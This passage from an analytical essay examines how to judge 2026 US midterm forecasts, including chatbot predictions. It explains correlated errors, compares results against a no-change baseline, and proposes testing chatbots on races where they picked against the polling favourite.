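Races in the same election tend to move together, so the 123 races are not 123 independent tests. *Not to Brag But I Predicted 95% of Last Night's Results Accurately* (Rasmussen, 2026) describes a machine-learning forecast that used no polls, and nearly all of its wrong calls were surprise wins for Democrats. FiftyPlusOne's middle forecast was 53 Democratic Senate seats and about 240 House seats (Morris, 2026, *Democrats win U.S. House, Senate in biggest incumbent-party defeat since Watergate*). That was closer than Grok's forecast but still too low in both chambers.

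Correlated errors can make many races only as informative as a few independent ones. If the errors in any two races have a correlation of *ρ*, the average error over *n* races is only as precise as it would be over *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent races. If *ρ* were 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, 123 races would be equivalent to about 3.27 independent ones. Adding the rest of the country would barely help, because the equivalent number can't exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

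A forecast can also score well across many races with little skill. Rasmussen called 97% of House races correctly, but Democrats gained about 45 seats, so predicting no change anywhere would have been right in about 90%. In the Senate, predicting no change would have been right in 26 of 35 races, or 74%. Rasmussen counted 87% correct the next morning, before Mississippi had gone to the Democrat. Rasmussen's forecast showed some skill, but much less than 97% suggests.

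Correlation also makes it hard to compare blind and briefed chatbots. The blind scenes leaned Republican in the races that decided the Senate, so they were bound to look bad in 2026, a very good year for Democrats. In 2016, 2020 and 2024, as Grok reminded Attkisson, the polls often underestimated Republicans. If that had happened again, the blind scenes might have looked insightful, while the briefed ones might have seemed to repeat the polls' mistake. The same applies to people. The commentator Clay Travis gave nine of the Senate races that Kimmins lists to Republicans and was right only about Nebraska, but the same habit would have made him look like an expert in a better year for Republicans.

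A correct call that follows the polls is evidence that the polls were right. To show that a chatbot adds something, a researcher would have to look at races where it had the polls and still picked against the favourite. Rational Ground's briefed scenes went against its model's favourite about a quarter of the time in close races, so its full data may contain such cases, though not many. If the chatbot picked against the favourite in five races and was right in four, coin tosses would do at least as well 19% of the time, and more often if the five results were correlated. Disagreements from several elections, recorded before each vote, would be a much better test.
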